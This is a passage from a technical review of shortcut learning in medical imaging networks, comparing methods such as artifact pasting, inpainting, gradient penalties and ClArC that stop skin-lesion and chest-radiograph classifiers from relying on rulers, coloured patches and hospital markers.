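The repair worked very well against frames in two of the three networks. Before the repair, pasting in a frame changed two thirds of ViT's predictions, always from benign to malignant. ViT had the highest F1 score of the three in the frame experiment, so its ordinary test results did not reveal the problem.

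The increase in errors was negligible for DenseNet, but EfficientNet lost 7.5 points of F1 with frames and ViT lost 8.6 with rulers. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues nevertheless describe the increase as negligible. At $p=1$, EfficientNet never saw an image without a pasted frame and lost 13.5 points, so the researchers recommend a value near 0.5. Their largest reported reductions in flips (38-fold for DenseNet, 2.7-fold for EfficientNet and 57-fold for ViT) use whichever $p$ worked best for each network. The published frame results for ViT at $p=0.25$ repeat most of EfficientNet's figures, presumably because of a copying error.

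The direction of the remaining flips suggests what causes them. For DenseNet at $p=0.5$, 60% of the remaining frame flips went from malignant to benign, the opposite of what the shortcut would produce. These flips may occur because the frame covers pixels or because of general instability. For EfficientNet and ViT, 87% and 97% still went from benign to malignant, so these networks probably still treated frames as a sign of cancer.

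The ruler results are harder to interpret. In the annotated images, rulers are more common in the malignant class (29.3% against 21.1%), yet pasted rulers mostly changed predictions from malignant to benign. The annotated sample may not reflect the training data, or the pasted rulers may have covered part of the lesion. If they covered the lesion, the changed predictions would not be evidence of a shortcut, and there would be little reason to expect pasting to remove them. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues also treated frames and rulers in separate training runs, so their results don't show how well the method handles several artifacts at once.

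### Erasing everything around the lesion

Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, annotated seven artifacts: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and coloured patches. They replaced everything outside the lesion with the matching pixels of the average training image, rather than painting out each artifact separately.

They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a network gives a random malignant image a higher malignancy score than a random benign one. Random guessing gives 50%. Erasing the background lowered the AUC from 86.3% to 81.5% on ISIC images. When they trained on ISIC and tested on the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection, erasing the background lowered the AUC from 83.5% to 77.1%.

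The drop on ISIC could mean only that the network had lost its shortcuts. This explanation is less convincing for the Atlas, where correlations specific to ISIC should help less. The skin around a lesion can contain legitimate diagnostic information, which is lost when the background is erased. Some of the loss on the Atlas may also come from errors in the lesion outlines, which a segmentation network produced.

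To measure reliance on the artifacts more directly, Bissoto and colleagues built "trap sets", in which the artifacts correlate strongly with the label in training and in the opposite direction at test time. Erasing the background raised ResNet-18's AUC on these sets from 44.7% to 62.4%, but raised that of Inception-v4, a larger network, only from 52.6% to 55.8%. Both networks still performed far worse on the trap sets than on ordinary test images.

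Traces survived because hair, gel bubbles and rulers often lie across the lesion, where this method changes no pixels. A network can also recognise an artifact from very little of it. When the researchers hid 90% of each image behind a black box, networks trained to detect the artifacts still reached AUCs from 71% for gel bubbles to 98% for patches.

Even removing the seven artifacts perfectly would have left other cues. In another experiment, Bissoto and colleagues covered the lesion with a black box and replaced the background, leaving little except the box's size and position. The network still reached an AUC of 67.0%. Size can be a valid clue to a diagnosis, but these photographs have no common scale, so a lesion's size in the picture depends partly on how the photograph was taken.

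### Letting a network do the cleaning

Painting out usually requires someone to outline the artifact. Müller, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Shortcut Removal*, instead place an image-editing network, which they call a lens, in front of the classifier. One part of the lens produces a map $A$ that marks where to edit, with values from 0 to 1, and the other produces replacement pixels $R$. The classifier then receives

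$$I'=A\cdot R+(1-A)\cdot I$$

in place of the original image $I$. During training, the classifier tries to lower its classification loss while the lens tries to raise it, so the lens learns to erase whatever the classifier relies on.

To prevent the lens from erasing the whole object, Müller and colleagues penalize it in proportion to $\max(\rho,\bar A)-\rho$, where $\bar A$ is the average of the map. The lens can edit up to a share $\rho$ of the image without penalty. This assumes that the shortcut is small and simple compared with the core feature.

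The lens experiments used grayscale ImageNet photographs of geese and pelicans. The training images had added marks that indicated the class. The test images had no such marks, and guessing would give about 50% accuracy on them.

| Training images | Accuracy without lens | Accuracy with lens |
|---|---|---|
| No added mark | 78.9% | 76.1% |
| Logo | 51.9% | 74.1% |
| Watermark | 52.4% | 61.0% |

The lens recovered most of the accuracy lost to the logo but only about a third of that lost to the watermark. The watermark was text across the entire picture, which fits poorly with the assumption that the shortcut is small.

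Müller and colleagues conclude that the lens does no harm when there is no shortcut. The clean result was 2.8 points lower with the lens (95% interval 73.3% to 78.9%) than without it (77.8% to 80.0%). With three runs per setting, the intervals overlap, so the drop may be chance, but the data are also compatible with a loss of several points. On CIFAR-10 without added marks, accuracy was 75.1% without the lens and 76.7% with it.

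The classifier can still be expected to lose some accuracy, though, because the lens erases small regions that help the classifier, whether or not they contain an artifact. In a clean photograph of a pelican, such a region could be the bill. The choice of $\rho$ matters for the same reason. When the shortcut was a dot on CIFAR-10 images, the best value was about 2.5%, roughly the area of the dot, and much larger values reduced accuracy on the original images. An engineer therefore needs a rough idea of the artifact's size and clean images to check the result on.

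### Coloured patches: painting out or dropping the images

Coloured patches are better suited to painting out than hair because they have clear outlines and usually lie beside the lesion. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, used 21,804 ISIC images in which 46% of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones had a patch. They trained an inpainting network on patch-free images to teach it to fill holes with skin. The available outlines sometimes missed the edges of the patches, and the network might have reconstructed a patch from the leftover pixels, so the researchers enlarged the outlines before filling them. They then retrained the classifier, a VGG-16, on the cleaned images.

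For the insertion test, they pasted patches into 361 malignant test images. This reduced the original classifier's sensitivity, the share of malignant lesions it recognised, from 88.6% to 19.1%. After retraining, the patches reduced sensitivity from 83.9% to 51.2%. Painting out prevented many of the missed cancers, but the patches still made the classifier miss an additional third or so of all the malignant lesions in the test. On the full, unmodified test set, retraining lowered sensitivity slightly, from 90.2% to 86.8%, and raised specificity, the share of benign lesions classified correctly, from 75.0% to 77.5%.

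Nauta and colleagues tested whether the pasted patches caused large drops in predicted malignancy merely by covering useful skin. When they inpainted the same areas instead, the large drops disappeared, so the patches themselves were responsible. They suggest that the retrained classifier responded unreliably to patches because its training images contained none.

Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues (2023), in *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal*, provide some support for this explanation. They trained a network on images without dark corners and tested it on 4,124 images that all had them. Adding synthetic dark corners to the training images improved the results, mainly because the network classified more of the non-melanoma images correctly. Dark corners had affected the original network's predictions even though it could not have learned a correlation with them from its training images.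 Removing an artifact from the training data therefore does not teach a network to ignore it.

Painting out can also introduce a new artifact. Only benign images had patches, so only benign images contained inpainted regions, and a network could learn to recognise these instead. Nauta and colleagues found little sign of this but warned that a more sophisticated classifier might do it. They propose inpainting random regions in other training images too, which, like pasting in, would make the artifact less tied to one class.

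Dropping the patched images avoids inpainting. In *S²COPE*, Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026) trained a model to describe images in short phrases, without telling it which artifacts to look for. On a set of 29,967 ISIC images, its phrases included "green circular patch". They used labels for the patched images to choose which phrases should trigger the filter, removed the 6,463 training images it flagged, and retrained a linear classifier on the rest. Pasting a patch onto correctly classified malignant images caused 74.9% of them to be misclassified before the filtering and 59.9% after it.

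One reason for the small improvement is that the filter found only 83.4% of the patched images. Since 95.5% of the flagged images had a patch, roughly 1,200 patched images would have remained in the training data. All of them came from a collection of benign lesions, so the patch still predicted "benign" perfectly, although it was rarer. The classifier may also have responded unreliably to the patch now that fewer training images contained it.

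The filter also removed more than 6,000 benign lesions along with their patches. Such a loss matters less in a web-scale dataset, where similar pictures are plentiful. Xiang and colleagues report only the patch-induced error rate for the two classifiers, so the effect on the classification of ordinary lesions is unclear.

In Nauta and colleagues' test, errors fell from about 78% to 39%, counted in the same way as a share of the malignant images classified correctly before patches were inserted. Painting out appears to have worked better than dropping, although the classifiers and datasets differ. Neither group tried pasting patches into malignant training images, which would have directly weakened the correlation and given the classifier examples of cancers beside patches.

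## Coloured patches beside skin lesions: penalising the model's use of the artifact

After Nauta and colleagues painted out the coloured patches in the training images, their classifier still missed many malignant lesions when they pasted a patch beside them. An engineer can instead leave the images as they are and add a term to the loss that grows with the classifier's use of the patch:

$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda L_{\text{use}}.$$

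Here $L_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The difficult part is defining $L_{\text{use}}$, which must measure the model's reliance on the patch as a number that training can lower. Some methods measure this reliance at the pixels, others in the activations of a layer.

### Penalising gradients inside a mask

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, measure reliance by the input gradient, which gives for each pixel how fast the output would change if that pixel changed slightly. Their method needs a mask $A$, in which $A_{nd}=1$ if pixel value $d$ of image $n$ should not matter and $A_{nd}=0$ otherwise. The penalty is

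$$L_{\text{use}}=\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2,$$

where $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. Pixels outside the mask add nothing, so the network remains free to use the lesion. One could also reward large gradients on the lesion, but gradients are often small far from the decision boundary even for pixels that matter, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be. Ross and colleagues prefer a penalty to deleting the marked pixels because masks may be imprecise.

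Engineers usually choose settings such as the penalty weight $\lambda$ by measuring accuracy on validation images. If those images contain the same artifact, this method favours networks that use the shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda$ until the penalty is about as large as the classification loss. In their tests, a much higher value made the network's predictions no better than random guessing.

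One test of the method used handwritten digits with a grey square in a random corner. The shade of the square encoded the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A small network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images and 55% on the test images. When masks marked the squares and training penalised the network for using them, its test accuracy matched that of the same network on ordinary digits, about 96%. Masking a small share of the images can be enough. On a toy dataset that two different rules could solve, penalising one rule on 50 images (0.2% of the data) made the network learn the other, as long as every training step included some of the masked images.

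Ross and colleagues also describe a version without human masks. They train a network, mark the pixels where its gradients are largest, train a new network with a penalty on those pixels, and repeat. On the digits, one repetition recovered the lost accuracy, but in some cases the last network relied on the grey squares again. A person who knows the subject still has to choose among the resulting networks.

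### Contextual decomposition and the skin patches

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, applied a different penalty to the coloured patches themselves. Contextual decomposition splits the class scores $g(x)$ into two parts,

$$g(x)=\beta(x)+\gamma(x),$$

where $\beta$ is the contribution of a chosen group of pixels and $\gamma$ is everything else. The calculation carries both parts forward through the network. A linear layer can process them separately, while a nonlinear layer needs a rule for dividing its output between them. The penalty is the absolute difference between $\beta$ and the importance that the user wants the group to have, which for a patch is zero. Because $\beta$ describes a whole group of pixels, it can include effects that arise only from their combination.

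The dataset contained 19,372 benign and 2,282 malignant lesions, and again only benign images had patches. Rieger and colleagues made the masks automatically. A segmentation program divided each image into regions of similar colour, and a filter marked the regions whose average colour was far from a typical light skin tone. This saves a lot of manual drawing, but on darker skin the filter would presumably mark healthy skin as an artifact. The researchers then trained only the final, fully connected layers of a VGG-16.

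| Training | AUC, test images without patches | AUC, all test images | F1, test images without patches | F1, all test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87% | 93% | 56% | 56% |
| Ordinary, patched images dropped | 88% | 93% | 59% | 58% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 75% | 86% | 46% | 44% |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 89% | 94% | 61% | 60% |

Contextual decomposition gave the best scores, although its lead over dropping the patched images was only one or two points. The scores also provide little evidence about the shortcut, because every patched test image is benign and the test therefore can't measure whether a patch makes a network miss a cancer. The higher AUC on all images may arise because the patched lesions are easier to classify, since the network trained without any patched images shows nearly the same rise.

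The evidence that the repaired network ignores the patches comes from attribution maps, in which the patches received less relevance than before. Rieger and colleagues did not paste patches beside malignant lesions, which would have directly tested whether a patch leads the network to classify a malignant lesion as benign. They noticed that both the original and the repaired network also used a second shortcut, rulers, which appeared in roughly 13% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones.

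Training conditions may partly explain the poor result for the input-gradient penalty. Lowering this penalty requires computing the gradient of a gradient, which takes much more memory. Rieger and colleagues had to use small batches and a low learning rate, and could not search widely for better settings. On the digits with grey squares, the gradient penalty (99.0%) worked as well as contextual decomposition (97.2%).

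The two methods did differ on digits whose colour revealed the class. With the colours inverted at test time, accuracy was 0.2% after ordinary training, 0.2% with the gradient penalty and 31.0% with contextual decomposition. No mask can separate colour from shape here, because both are in the same pixels, so Rieger and colleagues instead penalised the contribution of single pixels, which carry colour but no shape. An accuracy of 31% is still poor, since a network easily classifies the digits once the colour is removed.

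The artifact direction can also be used to make masks for artifacts with a clear outline. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) compute an attribution map for $v^\top a(x)$, the position of an image's activations $a(x)$ along the artifact direction $v$, instead of for a class score. They then turn the most relevant area into a mask. This produced usable outlines of rulers, coloured patches and pacemakers, but the maps marked only the edge of a black circle imitating the view through a microscope. A person can also check images ranked by $v^\top a(x)$, and the top-ranked images included rulers and pacemakers that earlier annotators had missed.

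### Less relevance without better predictions

One objection to penalising explanations is that training may improve the explanation without changing the prediction. An attribution map reduces a complicated function to one number per pixel, so many different functions have the same map. Any function whose map has small values in the patch area will satisfy the penalty, even if its predictions still depend on the patch.

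*From Hope to Safety* contains an unintended case of this kind. The researchers inserted a timestamp into ImageNet photographs and repaired a VGG-16 with the input-gradient penalty. The timestamp's share of relevance fell from 19.6% to 6.8%, but accuracy on timestamped images rose only from 43.5% to 49.6%, compared with 68.6% on clean ones. A penalty on the artifact direction left slightly more relevance on the timestamp (8.7%) but raised accuracy to 62.6%. Ranking the two repairs by their attribution maps would have put the less accurate one first. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation rather than input gradients, so the network had not simply learned to satisfy the measure in its loss.

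### Penalising the artifact direction

A mask also does not help with an artifact that covers the whole image, such as a colour cast, because it would penalise the model's use of the lesion along with its use of the artifact. Right Reason ClArC, introduced in *From Hope to Safety*, uses the artifact direction $v$ instead of a mask. It needs only a yes-or-no artifact label for each image used to fit $v$.

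Let $a$ be the activations at the chosen layer and $f(a)$ the output that the later layers compute from them. If the network ignores the artifact, a small step $\varepsilon$ along $v$ should not change the output. To first order,

$$f(a+\varepsilon v)-f(a)\approx \varepsilon\,\nabla_a f(a)\cdot v,$$

so the change disappears when the gradient has no component along $v$. Squaring that component penalises positive and negative effects alike, and the total loss becomes

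$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\big(\nabla_a f(a)\cdot v\big)^2.$$

As in augmentative ClArC, only the layers after the chosen one are free to change.

The linear classifier from the watermark example has weights $(0.8,1)$, so its gradient is $(0.8,1)$ everywhere. With $v=(1,0)$, the penalty is $0.64\lambda$, and training can remove it by lowering the first weight to zero. With the misdirected vector $(1,-0.5)$, the penalty is already zero at weights $(0.5,1)$, where the artifact still adds 0.5 to the score.

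A network with several classes has several outputs, so the penalty uses a weighted sum $m\cdot f(a)$ with one weight $m_k$ per class. Setting every weight to 1 can hide the artifact's effect. If a patch raises the "benign" score by 2 and lowers the "malignant" score by 2 for each unit along $v$, the effects add up to zero. *From Hope to Safety* recommends drawing each weight at random as $+1$ or $-1$ for every image. The products of different classes then cancel on average, which leaves

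$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_k m_k g_k\Big)^2\Big]=\sum_k g_k^2,$$

where $g_k$ is the slope of output $k$ along $v$. In the example this average is 8, and it can be zero only if no class score responds to the patch.

The weights can also restrict the repair to one class. In the ImageNet test the timestamp was a shortcut for "tench", a fish, but the direction for timestamps overlaps with features that help to recognise a digital clock. Adding the direction in a VGG-16, or projecting it out, lowered accuracy on clean images of such classes. A penalty with weight 1 for "tench" and 0 for every other class did not lower their accuracy, while penalising all the classes lowered it about as much as the other two repairs.

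Even a penalty of exactly zero guarantees only that small changes have no effect. For a step of size $c$, the change in the output is

$$f(a+cv)-f(a)=\int_0^c \nabla_a f(a+sv)\cdot v\;ds,$$

and the penalty controls the slope only at activations that occur in training. Suppose the "benign" output depends on the strength $s$ of a patch as $1/(1+e^{-20(s-0.5)})$, where $s$ is 0 without a patch and 1 with one. The slope is below 0.001 at both values, so the penalty is close to zero for every image. Yet adding a patch takes the output from almost 0 to almost 1. If only linear steps followed the penalised layer, the slope would be the same everywhere and this could not happen. *From Hope to Safety* applies the penalty at the last convolutional layer, after which few nonlinear steps remain, and this may be one reason why it works.

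### Accuracy with and without the artifact

The experiments in *From Hope to Safety* cover four datasets:

- Hand radiographs sorted into five age classes, with 20% of the images in one class made brighter.
- ISIC 2019 lesion images in eight classes, with a nearly invisible message hidden in the pixel values of 8% to 12.5% of the melanoma images.
- ImageNet, with a timestamp in half of the "tench" pictures. The researchers also added it to 0.1% of the images from all classes and relabelled those "tench", so this artifact is partly a planted backdoor.
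- CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which people with blond hair rarely wear a collar. The task is to recognise blond hair.

For the first three, the researchers measured accuracy on clean test images and again with the artifact in every image. For CelebA, they used real photographs with collars. Each cell below gives the percentage accuracy on clean images, then with the artifact.

| Dataset and network | No repair | Input-gradient penalty | Projective ClArC | Augmentative ClArC | Right Reason ClArC |
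|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiographs, VGG-16 | 78.8 / 49.8 | 78.8 / 49.8 | 78.9 / 77.4 | 77.8 / 69.0 | 78.8 / 77.7 |
| Radiographs, ResNet-18 | 75.1 / 46.3 | 74.5 / 47.9 | 75.0 / 70.7 | 74.8 / 57.4 | 71.1 / 74.2 |
| Radiographs, EfficientNet-B0 | 78.2 / 44.3 | 78.4 / 49.6 | 65.2 / 35.1 | 78.0 / 54.2 | 77.6 / 70.3 |
| ISIC 2019, VGG-16 | 76.2 / 34.9 | 76.7 / 42.8 | 75.1 / 49.0 | 75.2 / 49.5 | 74.3 / 57.0 |
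| ISIC 2019, ResNet-18 | 81.8 / 56.8 | 78.7 / 61.1 | 60.8 / 59.9 | 77.1 / 65.0 | 78.5 / 71.2 |
| ISIC 2019, EfficientNet-B0 | 84.2 / 62.9 | 83.1 / 68.7 | 19.7 / 29.6 | 77.7 / 72.8 | 78.7 / 75.6 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 68.7 / 43.5 | 68.6 / 49.6 | 68.3 / 62.6 | 67.7 / 60.9 | 68.5 / 62.6 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 66.7 / 52.9 | 66.4 / 59.1 | 67.0 / 61.7 | 65.0 / 63.3 | 66.5 / 64.0 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B0 | 73.9 / 53.2 | 73.9 / 59.1 | 74.1 / 54.6 | 71.4 / 69.9 | 73.9 / 70.8 |
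| CelebA, VGG-16 | 93.7 / 82.8 | 93.7 / 91.2 | 56.6 / 60.8 | 93.0 / 90.4 | 93.6 / 92.6 |
| CelebA, ResNet-18 | 96.8 / 58.3 | 95.5 / 74.7 | 96.5 / 64.4 | 96.1 / 62.9 | 95.8 / 75.3 |
| CelebA, EfficientNet-B0 | 96.6 / 58.3 | 95.4 / 75.6 | 96.8 / 55.0 | 96.7 / 60.6 | 92.0 / 77.6 |

Right Reason ClArC had the highest accuracy with the artifact in every row, tying with projection in one. Some of its leads are too small to matter. On CelebA with ResNet-18, for example, it beat the input-gradient penalty by 0.6 points, with a standard error of 2.8 on each figure. Its advantage over that penalty is much clearer for the brightness artifact, where the mask covers the entire radiograph.

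The repair lowered EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on clean lesion images by 5.5 points, several times the standard error, although *From Hope to Safety* states that it did not significantly hurt accuracy on clean images. That statement does hold for ImageNet. Projection was far less predictable. It worked almost perfectly for VGG-16 on the radiographs but ruined EfficientNet-B0 on the lesion images. The artifact in the lesion experiments was a hidden message, so the results do not establish how well the method would handle coloured patches.

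The penalty made VGG-16 training about 20% slower, compared with 73% for the input-gradient penalty. Setting $\lambda$ may take more effort, because the best value can differ greatly between networks. On the radiographs it was $10^8$ for VGG-16 and $5\cdot10^{11}$ for EfficientNet-B0.

### Projecting only under a condition

Projection needs no such tuning, but it also alters useful features that overlap with the artifact direction, even in clean images. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, looked at clean lesion images that lay far along the direction for "reflection", a bright spot of reflected light. They found pale skin and white skin patches, which may matter for the diagnosis. Their remedy is to project only when a condition holds:

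$$h_r(a)=\begin{cases}h(a) & \text{if the condition holds}\\ a & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $h$ is the usual projection. The condition can be that the network predicts a class associated with the artifact, that a separate detector finds the artifact, or both. For the coloured patches, the combined condition would leave a prediction of "malignant" alone and recompute a prediction of "benign mole" only if the detector finds a patch.

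With several known artifacts, the method projects out only those that meet their condition. If the columns of $V$ are the directions of these artifacts and $z$ is the mean activation of images without any of them, the map is

$$h(a)=a-V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top(a-z).$$

The inverse matrix corrects for overlap between the artifact directions. It does nothing about overlap between those directions and the core feature.

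Bareeva and colleagues tested this on FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds. In a version with ten classes, they placed up to ten kinds of background object in half of the training images of one class. Projecting out all ten directions lowered accuracy on clean images from 93.3% to 3.6% for ResNet-18, from 91.8% to 4.6% for VGG-16, and from 86.6% to 10.7% for EfficientNet-B0. With both conditions applied, accuracy was 93.3%, 91.8% and 83.4%, respectively.

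The conditions protect clean images, but the projection is just as destructive when it is applied. EfficientNet-B0 correctly classified 97.0% of images with the objects before the repair and 1.5% after conditional projection. The original accuracy may have depended heavily on the shortcut, because those objects appeared only with the class they indicated, but a network that had kept the core feature would have done far better than 1.5%.

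Another version had two classes and a planted backdoor. The researchers put a green box into a third of the training images of class 0 and relabelled those images as class 1. Unconditional projection raised ResNet-18's accuracy on images with the box from 12.1% to 100%, but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 98.8% to 40.1%. The reported F1 scores are consistent with a network that always answers "class 0". Such a network would score 100% on images with the box without recognising any bird, because every bird with a box belongs to class 0. Projecting only when the detector found a box did repair the network, giving 97.0% accuracy with the box and 97.6% without it.

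VGG-16 shows most clearly that reducing the relevance on the box need not improve predictions. Projecting when the network predicted class 1 halved that relevance, from 22.7% to 11.3%, but accuracy on images with the box stayed at 27.3%. Anyone checking only the attribution maps would have thought the correction had worked. Accuracy didn't change because unconditional projection pushed this network towards class 1, so recomputing a class 1 prediction with projection gave class 1 again.

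On ISIC 2019, Bareeva and colleagues projected out coloured patches, skin markers and reflections. Each cell gives two percentages: accuracy on clean lesion images, then accuracy when every image has an added reflection.

| Network | No repair | Always project | If the class matches | If the detector finds an artifact | If both hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.3 / 50.1 | 61.0 / 45.1 | 83.3 / 59.5 | 83.0 / 46.2 | 83.0 / 50.3 |
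| VGG-16 | 79.5 / 20.1 | 63.8 / 56.8 | 78.2 / 47.7 | 79.2 / 27.6 | 79.2 / 27.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3 / 57.9 | 51.5 / 51.7 | 78.6 / 65.7 | 83.5 / 59.8 | 84.4 / 63.0 |

Unconditional projection lowered accuracy on clean images by between 16 and 34 points. The combined condition recovered nearly all of that, but lost much of the improvement on images with reflections. For VGG-16, accuracy on those images rose by 37 points under unconditional projection and by only 7 under the combined condition. Bareeva and colleagues point out that the conditions are not always accurate, so the correction sometimes fails to start when it should. The class condition, which uses no detector, was the only one that clearly improved all three networks on images with reflections. With the detector alone, ResNet-18 did worse on these images than it had without repair (46.2% against 50.1%), although the researchers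 write that conditional projection consistently outperformed the unrepaired networks.

Pahde and colleagues later included conditional projection in their medical tests with ResNet-50, a 50-layer network. With this method, accuracy was 97% on clean endoscopy images and 92% on those with an inserted timestamp. On chest radiographs, it was 81% for clean images and 76% for those with raised brightness. On skin lesions, a black circle around the picture still reduced accuracy from 87% to 60%. They suggest looking for artifact directions in a representation that separates features more cleanly, such as one from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a larger set of features, with only a few active at a time.

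## Hospital tokens and text markers in chest radiographs

Before taking a chest radiograph, a technician often places a small metal token in the corner of the field of view to mark the patient's left or right side. The tokens and the text printed on the images vary between hospitals. A token predicts disease only indirectly, by identifying the hospital, because some hospitals have many more sick patients than others. This differs from the skin lesion data, where a coloured patch directly indicated the label "benign". Removing the token therefore helps only if nothing else in the image identifies the hospital.

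### A pneumonia classifier that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained separate DenseNet-121 models on radiographs from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and from both. They tested each model on new patients from these two hospitals and on 3,807 radiographs from the Indiana University network. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% at Indiana. The table gives the AUC on each test set.

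| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at one hospital did significantly worse at the other. Their smaller drops at Indiana could be due to chance, since Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images.

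The network reached an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals separately. The AUC is the share of pairs in which an image with pneumonia scores higher than one without. Given the two hospitals' pneumonia rates, about 73% of such pairs in the pooled test set consist of a Mount Sinai case and an NIH image without pneumonia, and a network can rank all of them correctly just by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues found that ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the image, gave an AUC of 0.861.

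Within these two hospitals, using the hospital is sound statistics. For an image $x$ from a hospital $h$ with pneumonia rate $\pi_h$, the log odds of pneumonia are

$$\log\frac{p(x\mid \text{pneumonia},h)}{p(x\mid \text{no pneumonia},h)}+\log\frac{\pi_h}{1-\pi_h}.$$

The second term is about −0.65 for Mount Sinai and −4.41 for NIH, so the same evidence in the lungs should give odds 43 times higher at Mount Sinai than at NIH. A correction learned from these two hospitals is useless or harmful at a third.

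Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital a radiograph came from. It was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.59% of Indiana images. Heatmaps showed especially strong contributions from the corners, where the tokens are. But when the researchers divided NIH images into a 7×7 grid, on average 36 of the 49 cells each indicated NIH with at least 95% certainty. This is weaker evidence of hospital-specific signals outside the corners than it seems, because a cell in a network's last convolutional layer also receives information from the pixels around it.

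Training at a single hospital does not remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable radiographs taken in the inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and the pneumonia rates were 41.1% and 32.8%, respectively. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with inverted greyscale. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

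They then varied the pneumonia rate at each training hospital. Each of five training cohorts had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall rate of 5%. With equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 on the two training hospitals and 0.732 at Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 at Indiana. The opposite imbalance gave 0.849 and 0.683. The increase on the training hospitals is clear, but the drop at Indiana is less certain because the confidence intervals for the balanced cohort (0.645 to 0.819) and the cohort with 9.9% at Mount Sinai (0.552 to 0.730) overlap.

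Balancing the cohort also works as a repair, because it makes the hospital uninformative without changing the images. However, matching the rates means leaving out many images. The network trained on all the available data from both hospitals had the highest AUC of any network at Indiana, 0.815, despite its shortcut. The drop from its AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test mostly reflects how misleading that test was.

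### Text markers in COVID-19 classifiers

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers often took their positive images from one collection and their negative images from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this design with 408 positive radiographs from publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. Networks trained on this dataset lost half of their predictive performance on images from a Spanish regional hospital system. Performance also dropped sharply when networks were trained on the Spanish data, where the positives and negatives also came from separate repositories, and tested on the first dataset.

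The researchers tested several other explanations for the gap. Simpler networks had the same gap. It also remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so different definitions of "positive" could not explain it.

Attribution maps often highlighted the markers for left and right. To test their influence, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, a roughly million-fold increase in the odds. Few of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had as large an effect. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to the top corners, where they tend to be in positive images, raised the log odds by 6.57. These results are for individual images, so they show that the networks used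 both cues but not how much the cues mattered on average.

Shoulder position differed in the same way between positive and negative images in both datasets, so a network that relies on it can also perform well at an outside hospital. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that good external performance does not establish that a network recognizes the disease, and that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance.

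### Cropping the borders

Cropping can remove tokens and text that sit near the edges of a radiograph. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, tested how much information about an image's source remains after cropping. They took 100,000 frontal radiographs from each of four public datasets, three American and one Spanish, and gave them the same file format, compression setting and size. They cropped each image tightly to the lungs, covered the two top corners with black patches, and normalised its pixel values. The patches were the same size and in the same place in every image, so they added no information.

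A ResNet-50 still identified the source dataset with an F1 score of 99.3%, where guessing would give about 25% accuracy. It scored 99.0% when everything except the heart, the lungs and their main vessels was erased, and 88.6% when only thin white outlines of the organs remained on a black background. Dack and Dai kept each patient's images on one side of the split, so the network could not score well by memorizing patients.

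Several things can reveal the source after the token has gone:

- **Exposure and processing.** Trivedi, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning models for COVID-19 chest x-ray classification*, tried to identify the source from a histogram of pixel intensities, which contains no shapes at all. They reached an AUC of 0.75 across five collections, against 0.5 for guessing. Among COVID-19 patients only, with a sixth collection added, it was 0.83, so a difference in diagnosis was not responsible.
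- **Resolution.** Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, note that public datasets went through different downsampling and contrast adjustment before release. Giving all the files the same size afterwards need not undo this.
- **Patients.** *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020) reports that networks can read age and body mass index from a radiograph with high accuracy. DeGrave and colleagues found the same for sex and for the direction of the X-ray beam, which is often different for patients who cannot stand. A hospital with older or sicker patients will have recognisably different images, as scanners with a colour cast do for tissue slides.

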